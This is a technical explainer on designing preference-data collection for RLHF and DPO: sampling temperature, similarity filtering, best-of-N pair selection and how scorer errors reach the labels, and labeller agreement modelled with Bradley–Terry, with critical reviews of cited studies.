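*InCo-DPO* (2025) sampled five responses per prompt from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with a stronger model writing the first four tokens of each response. A reward model scored the five, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. The reported win rate comes from an AI judge that compared the trained model with GPT-4. Policy consistency measures how closely the responses match what the policy itself would write.

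| Temperature | Average reward | Reward gap within pairs | Policy consistency | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

Between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, the gap within pairs grew by 9% while the average reward hardly changed. Raising the temperature in this range therefore spread the responses out without making them worse on average, at least according to the reward model. The paper explains the peak at 0.7 by arguing that pairs sampled at lower temperatures are too similar for the model to learn much from them, while those sampled at higher temperatures stray too far from the policy. The steady rise in the gap supports the first half of that explanation, but the evidence for the peak is weak. With 805 test prompts,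 each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the whole range in the last column.

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) tested different kinds of rejected responses on school mathematics problems, always pairing them with a correct chosen response. Random, unrelated text helped least. Wrong answers to the same problem helped more, and those sampled at a suitable temperature helped more than those sampled at a high one. This is probably because a wrong answer sampled at a low temperature looks much like a right one, so the model has to learn where the reasoning fails. In a separate chat experiment with a Mistral model, lowering the temperature improved the trained model as long as the temperature stayed above 1. Much lower temperatures made the responses too similar and the results worse.

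In both papers, the best temperature is high enough to avoid near-duplicate responses but low enough to avoid pairs that are too easy to judge. The papers report different best temperatures for different models, so this pattern is a better guide than either number.

A theoretical result suggests that sampling temperature can matter even with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy DPO learns is independent of how the responses were sampled only if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they don't, no set of scores fits every comparison, and the learned policy is a compromise that depends on how often each response appears. Temperature changes those frequencies, so two teams with the same prompts and labellers but different temperatures could end up with different policies. The proof doesn't show how large the difference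 would be at the temperatures people use in practice.

### One temperature for both responses, or two

If both responses come from one checkpoint at the same temperature, each is equally likely to be the better one. Using different temperatures usually gives one response an advantage. Where lower temperatures give better responses, as in the summarisation project, labellers will prefer the lower-temperature response more often.

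Sampling the two responses at different temperatures can produce a narrower quality gap than sampling both at the higher temperature. Suppose one response is drawn at T = 0 and the other at a temperature where rewards have standard deviation s, so only the second response's reward varies. If the T = 0 response is better by 0.5s on average, it wins 69% of the time, but the average gap is only 0.90s, compared with 1.13s for two responses drawn at the higher temperature. The mixed pair has the wider gap only when the T = 0 response is better by at least about 0.95s on average, and at that point it wins 83% of the time.

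The drawback is that the reward model can predict many labels from the effects of temperature on the wording. It may learn to favour safe, probable wording and to mark down anything unusual, including good ideas that the policy rarely writes. Training against this reward model could narrow the policy further and make the next round of pairs more alike. Nobody seems to have tested this with human labellers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

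*Llama 2* varied the temperature together with the model variant, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A developer who wants a range of temperatures can vary the temperature between pairs but use the same one for both responses in a pair, which keeps the benefit of variety and avoids most of the risk of bias. Recording the temperature with each response is easy and allows a check for bias later.

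### Filtering out pairs that are too alike

Even at a well-chosen temperature, some prompts yield two responses that give essentially the same answer. Developers can remove these pairs before paying anyone to read them. For Seed1.5-VL, a 2025 model that handles images and text, ByteDance sampled responses from its best in-house models with top-p sampling, then filtered them by edit distance, semantic similarity and length before human annotators saw them.

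Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text makes it comparable across prompts. "Bring water and sunscreen" and "Take water and sunscreen" differ by one word in four, or 25%. Edit distance does not detect paraphrases, where two responses give identical advice in entirely different words. To remove these pairs, a semantic filter compares content vectors, like those in *TaP*, and discards pairs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction.

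ByteDance describes its third step only as "length-balancing". Presumably it kept the candidates for a prompt from differing too much in length, which would stop labellers from simply choosing the longer one. Balancing length too strictly would make it harder for labellers to favour a short answer when the question deserves one.

Responses with similar wording can differ in quality. "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1648" and the same sentence with 1658 differ by one character, so both filters would probably discard the pair, even though only the first is correct. The same problem arises when one faulty line separates two programs, or a missing "not" separates two pieces of medical advice. For factual and coding prompts, a developer would do better to discard only exact duplicates and pairs that reach the same final answer by the same steps.

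Filtering also tilts the dataset towards creative requests, because factual questions produce the most repetition after RLHF and a uniform threshold removes more of them. ByteDance's annotators, like Meta's for Llama 3, made up for some of the missing variety by editing. Besides ranking the candidates, they picked the response that needed the least editing and corrected or improved it.

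## Deciding how many responses to draw and which two to show

Filtering requires spare responses, so a developer also has to decide how many to sample for each prompt. The simplest design is to sample two and ask a labeller to compare them. Another is to sample several and ask the labeller to rank them all. A developer who already has a reward model can also sample many responses, score them and show the labeller only two.

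Sampling costs little compared with labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human label for one pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), sampling five responses to each of 100,000 prompts cost about $6,000, or 1.2 cents per response. At that price and 40 cents a label, a developer who samples eight responses per prompt instead of two can afford about 15% fewer labelled prompts on the same budget. Ranking all the responses costs more than labelling one pair, because the labeller has to read every response.

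### Ranking several responses

K responses to one prompt form K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster. Their reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts, so the rankings must have produced roughly 198,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

These comparisons are not independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so 36 separate labels could carry up to 36 bits. Nine responses have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half as much. For four responses, the limit is 4.6 bits, against 6 for separate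 labels. One mistake can also affect many pairs. A labeller who misses a serious error and ranks the worst of nine responses first gets eight pairs wrong.

The overlap caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training labels at the expense of new ones. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so with K = 9 the model trained on the same text eight times in one pass, and it already tended to overfit after seeing its data once. The team therefore treated all the comparisons for a prompt as one training example and averaged their losses:

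loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × Σ log σ(r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ))

The sum runs over every pair in which the labeller ranked response yᵢ above yⱼ. The reward model now scores each response once and uses the nine scores for all 36 comparisons, which greatly reduces computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model no longer overfitted and was much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

Averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss, as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. But weighting prompts equally probably overcorrects, because a ranking of nine responses can carry four times as much information as a ranking of four.

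Labellers can instead be asked only for the best response, which is less work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, asked labellers to pick the best of four. It reports that its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. A choice among four carries at most two bits of information and leaves the order of the other three unknown.

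### Letting a reward model choose the pair

With a reward model available, the usual choice is to show the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of N responses. To see how the gap between them grows, take any level of quality x, and let F(x) be the fraction of the checkpoint's responses that fall below it. The level lies between the best and the worst of N responses unless all N fall on the same side, so the probability that it lies between them is 1 − F(x)^N − (1 − F(x))^N. Adding this up over all levels gives the average gap:

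average gap = ∫ [1 − F(x)^N − (1 − F(x))^N] dx

The table gives the result for a normal distribution with standard deviation s, assuming for now that the scores match true quality. It also covers a milder rule, which pairs the best response with another chosen at random.

| Responses drawn (N) | Average gap, best and worst | Average gap, best and random other | Both above the median, best and worst | Both above the median, best and random other |
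|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13s | 1.13s | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.06s | 1.37s | 6% | 35% |
| 8 | 2.85s | 1.63s | 0.4% | 43% |
| 16 | 3.53s | 1.88s | under 0.01% | 47% |

Each doubling of N widens the gap between the best and worst responses by less than the one before, and it makes best–worst pairs in which both responses are good rarer. Both responses are better than the checkpoint's median in a quarter of pairs drawn at random, but in only one in 256 pairs made from the best and worst of eight. A reward model needs such comparisons later, when the policy has improved and most of its responses are good. Pairing the best response with a random other one preserves these comparisons but narrows the gap.

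Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. Suppose a developer always records the best of N responses as preferred to a fresh random draw. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the following score for a response that beats a fraction F of the checkpoint's output, leaving aside a constant and assuming that no single response is common:

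r = (N − 1) log F

The scores rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between them depend on N. For N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile scores 4.1 higher than the median response, while one at the 99th percentile scores only 0.67 higher than one at the 90th. On a normal distribution, the true differences are similar, at 1.28 and 1.04 standard deviations. The distortion arises because the selection itself decides which response counts as preferred. If a scorer only picks the two responses and a person labels them, the label still reflects that person's preference.

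With limited data, a larger N spreads the learned scores further apart, so the reward model can make bigger errors and still rank the responses correctly. But it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer kinds of response, so the model learns little about the rest. In a synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 was as good or better, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

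Pukdee and colleagues also tested responses written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model instead of human labellers. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. In this test, N = 2 matched the accuracy of N = 16 as the data grew but never exceeded it. They conclude that developers should use a larger N when labels are scarce.

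That advice saves human comparisons only if a machine selects the best response. The paper says finding it takes about log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose once. If people made those comparisons, they would need 30,720 for 2,048 prompts with 16 responses each, nearly four times the 8,192 that the design was supposed to save.

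The scores of the responses in the pool matter as well as N. Pukdee and colleagues varied how often responses in different score ranges entered the pool before selection. For safety prompts, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most clearly, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Their explanation is that a reward model learns to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones more easily when there are many mediocre responses in between. A developer collecting safety labels might therefore keep some samples from a weaker checkpoint.

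### How the scorer's errors reach the labels

If the scores correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, the average true gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight responses falls from 2.85s to 1.42s. In about one pair in seven, the higher-scoring response is the worse one. These pairs are useful because the labeller can correct the scorer's ranking, but they get false labels if a developer skips the labeller and records the higher-scoring response as preferred.

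Labellers cannot correct the choice of pair, however. If the scorer overrates long answers, it will repeatedly pair a long answer with a short one, and the next reward model will learn much more about length than about anything the scorer misses. If the scorer can't recognise a wrong date, the selected responses will differ in accuracy about as much as two random ones would, but they will differ far more in the qualities it does measure. Those qualities will decide most of the labels. A new reward model trained only on such pairs can therefore miss the same errors as the old one, even if every labeller is careful.

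Showing the labeller the scores makes this worse. In ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), human annotators compared several candidates on a five-point scale, and the latest reward models ranked the candidates for them in advance. ByteDance presents this as a way to speed up annotation and make judgements more consistent. Some of the consistency may come from annotators accepting the suggested order, and labels produced that way add nothing to what the reward model already contained. The developer could check for this by hiding the suggested order from a random subset of annotators and comparing their rankings with the others'.

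The safest arrangement is to hide the scores from labellers, randomise which response appears first, and reserve a share of the prompts for pairs sampled without using the scorer. These pairs show what the scorer would have left out, and they provide an unbiased test of later reward models.

Developers can also choose pairs by criteria other than the widest reward gap. *DCRM* (2025) compares all possible pairs of candidates and selects the one that scores highest on a measure relating the reward gap to how much the two texts differ. It reports that higher scores were associated with better training results. PILAF and the active selection method proposed by Han and colleagues instead aim for the pairs whose labels should be most informative.

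### When best against worst stopped helping

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested selecting pairs from between 5 and 200 responses per prompt. A reward model made all the preference labels, so the results are not direct evidence about human labelling. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, each in an instruction-tuned version and in a pretrained version that they first fine-tuned on chat data. Each model sampled its own responses at a temperature of 0.8, and those that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model, and the win rate was adjusted for length.

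The instruction-tuned Llama won 23.8% of these comparisons before training. Training it on the best and worst of two responses raised its win rate to 31.9%. The win rate rose to 45.2% with five responses and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% in a later run with 400. The instruction-tuned Mistral also improved slightly before getting worse, while the pretrained Mistral declined and the pretrained Llama fluctuated without improving.

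To find out which end of the range caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven form 21 kinds of pair, and they trained each of the four models separately on each kind. In most cases the best result came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two standard deviations below it. For the instruction-tuned Llama, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, compared with 34.6% when the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the chosen one, at the upper end of the range. Training on any of the 21 kinds of pair improved all four models.

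A smaller set of runs with 400 responses per prompt shows the pattern clearly for the same Llama model:

| Position of the rejected response | Win rate, chosen = highest score | Win rate, chosen = 2 standard deviations above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
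| 1 standard deviation above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above mean | 28.4% | – |

The problem comes from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Choosing a higher-scoring rejected response adds 7 to 11 percentage points to the win rate, while replacing the highest-scoring response with a less extreme one makes little difference. Xiao and colleagues call the position two standard deviations below the mean crucial for the rejected response. Their results support a looser conclusion, that when the chosen response has the highest score, any rejected response between the mean and two standard deviations below the mean does about equally well. With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, too large to separate these options.

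The change needed is small. If scores follow a bell curve, only four or five responses in 200 fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. Replacing the lowest-scoring of 200 responses with roughly the fifth-lowest raised the Llama model's win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Of the six kinds of pairs they tracked, pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss, but the resulting models did worse than those trained on more moderate pairs. The policy could easily tell the two responses apart without learning much that helped on new questions. Perhaps the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is often obviously broken, such as by cutting off early or answering a different question, and a decent model gains little from learning to avoid that.

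Their mathematical argument is weaker. They claim that very wide gaps in reward-model scores provide little learning signal because the loss flattens out as the gap grows. But DPO's loss contains the policy's own log-probability ratios, which are zero for every pair at the start of training, however far apart the scores are. They also approximate the best response's average distance from the mean as √(2 log N) standard deviations, which is accurate only for very large N. At N = 8, this gives a best–worst gap of 4.08 standard deviations instead of 2.85.

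They propose drawing many responses, then pairing the highest-scoring one, as the chosen response, with the lowest-scoring of a random five, as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below if scores are normally distributed. That is still within the range that worked well. With this method, performance rose for all four models as the number of responses grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop between 100 and 200 for the instruction-tuned Llama. With a second reward model, performance rose similarly and then levelled off.

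The remedy's advantage over drawing five responses is less certain. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% with 400 responses, against 45.2% in their own run with the best and worst of five. They also quote an earlier team's result of 48.2% for the same model with five responses and DPO. Drawing 80 times as many responses therefore improves the result by somewhere between one and four points.

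Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to human labels. The scorer's choice was final, whereas a person could have overruled it, and the labels were used to train a policy through DPO without a separate reward model. Pukdee and colleagues did train reward models. When they had few pairs, pairing the best of up to 16 responses with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random other response. When they had many pairs, the two methods worked about equally well. Moderate selection helped in both papers. For a developer paying people to label, drawing 5 to 16 responses seems sensible, and neither paper gives a reason to draw hundreds.

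### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Preselection uses one human label per prompt, so it takes almost nothing away from the number of prompts. Ranking does, and whether it is worth it depends on where the labeller's time goes. Suppose most of the time goes into reading, and a budget covers the reading of 36,000 responses:

| Design | Prompts | Comparisons | Most information the labels can carry |
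|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 bits |
| Rankings of four | 9,000 | 54,000 | 41,000 bits |
| Rankings of nine | 4,000 | 144,000 | 74,000 bits |

On this assumption, rankings of nine provide four times as much information as pairs but cover fewer than a quarter as many prompts. If labellers spend most of their time deciding, however, this advantage disappears. Sorting nine responses by comparing two at a time can take 19 comparisons. The same effort would label 19 separate pairs, which carry up to 19 bits instead of 18.5 and cover 19 prompts instead of one. Ranking therefore suits tasks in which every response refers to the same long document, because the labeller reads the document only once, while pairs suit short chat replies.

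In the closest experiment on the value of additional prompts, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024, *Does RLHF Scale?*) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics problems. One series used every problem and varied the number of solutions per problem from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per problem and varied the number of problems, starting from an eighth of the set. The smallest training set in each series had 55,000 solutions, so the two can be compared directly. The researchers measured how well each reward model picked out correct answers from a chat model's attempts at new problems. For training sets of equal size, more problems consistently beat more solutions per problem, and accuracy rose almost in a straight line as problems were added.

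These reward models learned whether a solution was correct, which is a different task from predicting a preference. The result probably still applies in part, because a new prompt adds a new subject and new kinds of error, while a ninth response to an old prompt often repeats the first eight. Meta relied on the same reasoning when it chose pairs over rankings for *Llama 2*. The argument fails where good prompts are scarce. A hospital with 500 real patient questions cannot easily find 5,000, so rankings would make better use of each question.

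Additional responses have some value in test sets. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, using simulated annotators. With more responses, test set accuracy better predicted the reward model's performance in best-of-N sampling, though the benefit faded quickly with a small annotation budget. There was no significant benefit for policies trained with PPO.

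When a prompt's responses are nearly all alike, neither more draws nor a ranking will help much. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tests comparisons between responses to two different prompts. With a reward model standing in for the annotators, these comparisons produced substantially better reward models than comparisons within one prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a single prompt were close in quality, simulated by taking the middle two of ten. Cross-prompt labels also show how good a response to one prompt is relative to a response to another, which ordinary pairs cannot. People may find these comparisons much harder than a reward model does, since they could have to decide whether a fairly good poem is better than a fairly good explanation of a tax form.

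## Predicting and measuring how often labellers agree

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often choose differently. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice, and two people who guessed at random would agree about 50% of the time. A developer can measure this rate before training anything by sending each of a few hundred pairs to two labellers. It gives an indication of how wide the quality gaps between paired responses are.

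### From the quality gap to the agreement rate

The Bradley–Terry model predicts the rate. If the quality gap is g, each labeller chooses the better response with probability p = σ(g). Two labellers agree if both choose the better response, which has probability p², or if both choose the worse one, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

| Quality gap | One labeller chooses the better response | Two labellers agree | A majority of three chooses the better response |
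|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 68% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 99% |

Agreement understates how often labellers are right. At a gap of 1, a labeller chooses the better response 73% of the time, but two labellers agree on only 61% of pairs. Small gaps also raise agreement only slightly above chance. For g below about 1, the formula is close to 0.5 + g²/8, so doubling a small gap roughly quadruples the excess over chance, but that excess starts very small.

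A real batch contains gaps of many sizes, so its agreement rate is the average over all of them. If both responses in each pair come from one checkpoint whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, averaging the formula over their gaps gives 55% agreement for s = 0.5, 64% for s = 1 and 76% for s = 2. With s = 1, replacing one of the two responses with one from a checkpoint whose average reward is higher by 1 raises agreement only from 64% to 68%.

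Different distributions of gaps can produce the same average agreement rate. If every pair has a gap of 1.5, labellers agree on 70% of pairs. They also agree on 70% if half the pairs are exact ties and the other half have a gap of 3.

The formula assumes that both labellers are equally careful, choose independently, must pick one of the two responses and want the same things. Carelessness lowers agreement most at large gaps, where agreement should be highest. If one label in ten is a random guess, agreement at a gap of 3 falls from 91% to 83%.

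A bias that labellers share inflates their agreement. Suppose two responses are equally good, but each labeller chooses whichever appears second 73% of the time. If two labellers see the responses in the same order, they agree 61% of the time, as if there were a gap of 1. Randomising the order separately for each labeller removes this false agreement.

It is hard to tell from choices alone whether labellers favour a response because of its position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Either the position influenced them or stronger models had written more of the second responses. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), annotators chose the first response more often, by 43% to 37%, but they also rated the first responses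 higher when they saw each response alone, which points to a difference in quality.

The formula fails most seriously when people want different things. If 70% of people firmly prefer response A and 30% firmly prefer B, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. From that rate, the formula would give a gap of about 0.8 that everyone shares, but each person actually sees a wide gap, and they disagree about which response is better.

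### Agreement in the summarisation project

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement among the researchers, among the labellers and between the two groups. They left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises the agreement figures. Their margins are one standard error.

| People compared | Pairs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Two high-temperature samples from one PPO policy | About 65% |
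| Two researchers | Two samples from the small supervised model | 73% ± 4% |
| Two researchers | High-temperature supervised sample and human reference | About 80% |
| Two researchers | Comparisons they had discussed with each other | About 95% |
| Labeller and researcher | Two samples from the small supervised model | 77% ± 2% |
| Labeller and researcher | Estimate for the reward model's training data | 73% ± 3% |
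| Two labellers | The reward model's training data | 72% |

The two kinds of pair differ in more than their quality gap, so converting the researchers' agreement rates of 65% and 80% into gaps of 1.2 and 2.1 could mislead. One kind contains two texts from a single policy after reinforcement learning. The other contains a machine's text, possibly with slips from the high temperature, and a person's. The human summary may also differ in style, which could make the choice easier even if the quality gap is no wider. Separating these effects would require comparing pairs from different sources at the same quality gap, and these figures don't include that comparison.

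The 95% also needs a different interpretation, because people who discuss a comparison no longer choose independently. The high rate suggests that many disagreements arose because one researcher had missed something in the text. Differences in taste would more often survive a discussion. But some researchers may have given in without being persuaded.

The researchers trained the labellers on shared examples, explained their own choices on some of them, and kept only the labellers who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement. Even so, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. A project that recruits people without this training should expect less agreement.

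When the team combined three labels on the same comparison and took the majority, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts a rise to 78% if every pair had the same gap, and to about 75% if the gaps followed a bell curve around zero. If half the pairs were exact ties and the rest were easy, agreement would reach only 73%, because a majority vote can't improve agreement on ties. The observed gain therefore suggests that many of the pairs had moderate gaps, but doesn't establish it, because the figures cover only comparisons that enough people had labelled and have no margins of error.

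### Agreement on chat responses

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies that collected new labels on pairs from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. The study used 300 people recruited online, and three of them judged each of 1,000 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a choice between two responses, this corresponds to a raw agreement rate of roughly 62%, or a uniform gap of about 1.1. The new labels matched the single label in the original data 59% of the time. Bai and colleagues had reported agreeing with their own annotators 63% of the time.

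Dsouza and Kovatchev used 720 of the pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They had 33 computer science students label them, with two students per pair. The students could also answer that neither response was better. The two students gave the same answer for 59% of pairs, and agreement rises to 81% if "neither" counts as compatible with any answer.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 72% for summaries, because Stiennon and colleagues excluded indifferent answers. A comparable figure can be calculated from the published shares. Annotators gave opposite answers on 19% of pairs, and exactly one of the two was indifferent on 22%. Since 20% of all labels were "neither", both must have been indifferent on about 9%. They chose the same side on the remaining 50% or so. When both took a side, they therefore agreed about 72% of the time, the same rate as the summarisation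 labellers. Developers who offer a tie option should publish enough detail for readers to calculate this rate.

Dsouza and Kovatchev mainly wanted to know whether some pairs are hard to judge regardless of how the question is asked. The same students also rated each response separately, from 1 to 5, at a different time. The researchers called a pair or response ambiguous if its two annotators' ratings differed by at least three points. Few cases were ambiguous in both formats. The overlap score was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same cases were ambiguous in both. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators than on the pair.

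That conclusion may be too strong, because with only two labellers per pair, whether they disagree is partly luck. At a gap of 1, two labellers disagree 39% of the time. If a team labelled these pairs in two rounds, using the same format and collecting two new labels per pair each time, the pairs with disagreements would overlap only partly between rounds. Collecting several labels per pair in each format would give a fairer test.

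### Graded labels as a measure of the gap

A single choice shows which response a labeller preferred but very little about how strongly. Graded labels record that strength directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then stated whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

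The average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' average helpfulness scores. When annotators judged one response much better, the scores usually differed by three or four points. When they judged it slightly better, the scores most often differed by one point. When the scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so a direct comparison can detect differences that a five-point rating misses.

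The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well a graded label measures the gap. Each annotator scored the responses and stated a preference in the same task, and may have made one fit the other. Wang and colleagues also averaged over several annotators, which reduces random error. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students rated and compared the same responses on separate occasions, the correlation for individual annotators was 0.55.

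A retest is a more demanding check because people have to repeat a preference after some time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited people to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

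| First choice | Repeated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more stable, as expected if they reflect wider gaps. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The repeat rates may also slightly underestimate agreement, because a participant who answered "about the same" the second time counted as not repeating the choice. Participants changed their minds notably often, even about strong preferences and about questions they themselves had asked.

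Labellers also use the grades differently: one may choose "much better" where another would choose "better". In the summarisation project, labellers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers worked out a threshold for each labeller above which they expected to agree with that person's labels 80% of the time. A developer who wants to compare grades across labellers needs a similar adjustment.

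### Small gaps and overlooked differences

Low agreement can also occur when the gap is wide but hard to notice. One response might contain a false claim about a medicine in its last paragraph and otherwise read as well as the other. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this possibility to the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the gap by an attention factor:

log odds of choosing response A = η + β × (r(A) − r(B))

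Here β measures how strongly the true gap between the responses affects the labeller's choice, and η is a fixed leaning, such as a preference for the response on the left. The ordinary model has β = 1 and η = 0. With η = 0, a gap of 0.2 with β = 1 and a gap of 2 with β = 0.1 both give log odds of 0.2, so labellers choose the better response 55% of the time. More labels of the same kind do not help distinguish these cases, because they only make the estimate of the product of β and the gap more precise.

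De Langis and colleagues found some evidence that labellers overlook differences. They blurred the text on screen, so that people had to reveal it with the mouse as they read, and recorded where the mouse went. People often skipped words towards the end of a response, and skipped more of the response they rejected. A flaw near the end of a long answer may therefore have little influence on the label. However, people who agreed with each other had not read a noticeably larger share of the text than people who disagreed, so skipping did not obviously make the labels worse.

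Xing argues that the time a person takes to choose between two options can reveal the size of the gap between them, which the label does not. In an experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest.

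Earlier work used the same relationship to learn preferences from fewer comparisons. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times helped most with strong preferences. This makes sense under Bradley–Terry, because a labeller chooses the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 3 and 98% at a gap of 4, and telling these rates apart takes many labels. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) designed a training loss that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

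Response time will probably be a weaker measure for chat responses, because people spend most of that time reading. In the mouse-tracking study, people who disagreed took 7% longer to read each word than people who agreed (338 milliseconds against 315), a difference too small to classify an individual pair. People who disagreed also went back and forth between the two responses more often, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision. But people who agreed were more likely to return to a passage at all, perhaps because they were checking a choice they had already made.

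Response time is also an unreliable way to find overlooked differences, because a labeller who never notices a false claim may decide quickly or may hesitate over two answers that seem equally good. The bars experiment does not show which is more common, because nothing about the bars was hidden. Expert review of a sample of low-agreement pairs would be a more direct way to look for such errors. Stiennon and colleagues also changed the task to draw attention to details. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

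### Near ties and contested pairs

A near tie and a contested pair can have the same agreement rate. In a near tie, the responses are about equally good and nobody has much reason to prefer either. In a contested pair, some people clearly prefer one response and others clearly prefer the other. Two versions of the same greeting are likely to be a near tie, while a blunt and a gentle reply to somebody in distress may be contested.

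Asking the same people twice separates the two cases. In a near tie, a person repeats the first choice about half the time. In a contested pair, each person keeps choosing the same response. If pᵢ is the probability that labeller i chooses response A, then, averaged over labellers,

repeat rate − agreement rate = 2 × variance of pᵢ

When all labellers have the same probability of choosing A, the variance is zero and they agree with each other as often as with themselves. When half always choose A and half always choose B, the variance is 0.25, the repeat rate is 100% and the agreement rate is 50%. The calculation requires labellers to judge the pair afresh the second time, so the delay has to be long enough for them to forget their first choice.

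*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a pattern close to the contested case, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were rather than which was better. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. They seem to have applied fairly steady standards that differed from person to person.

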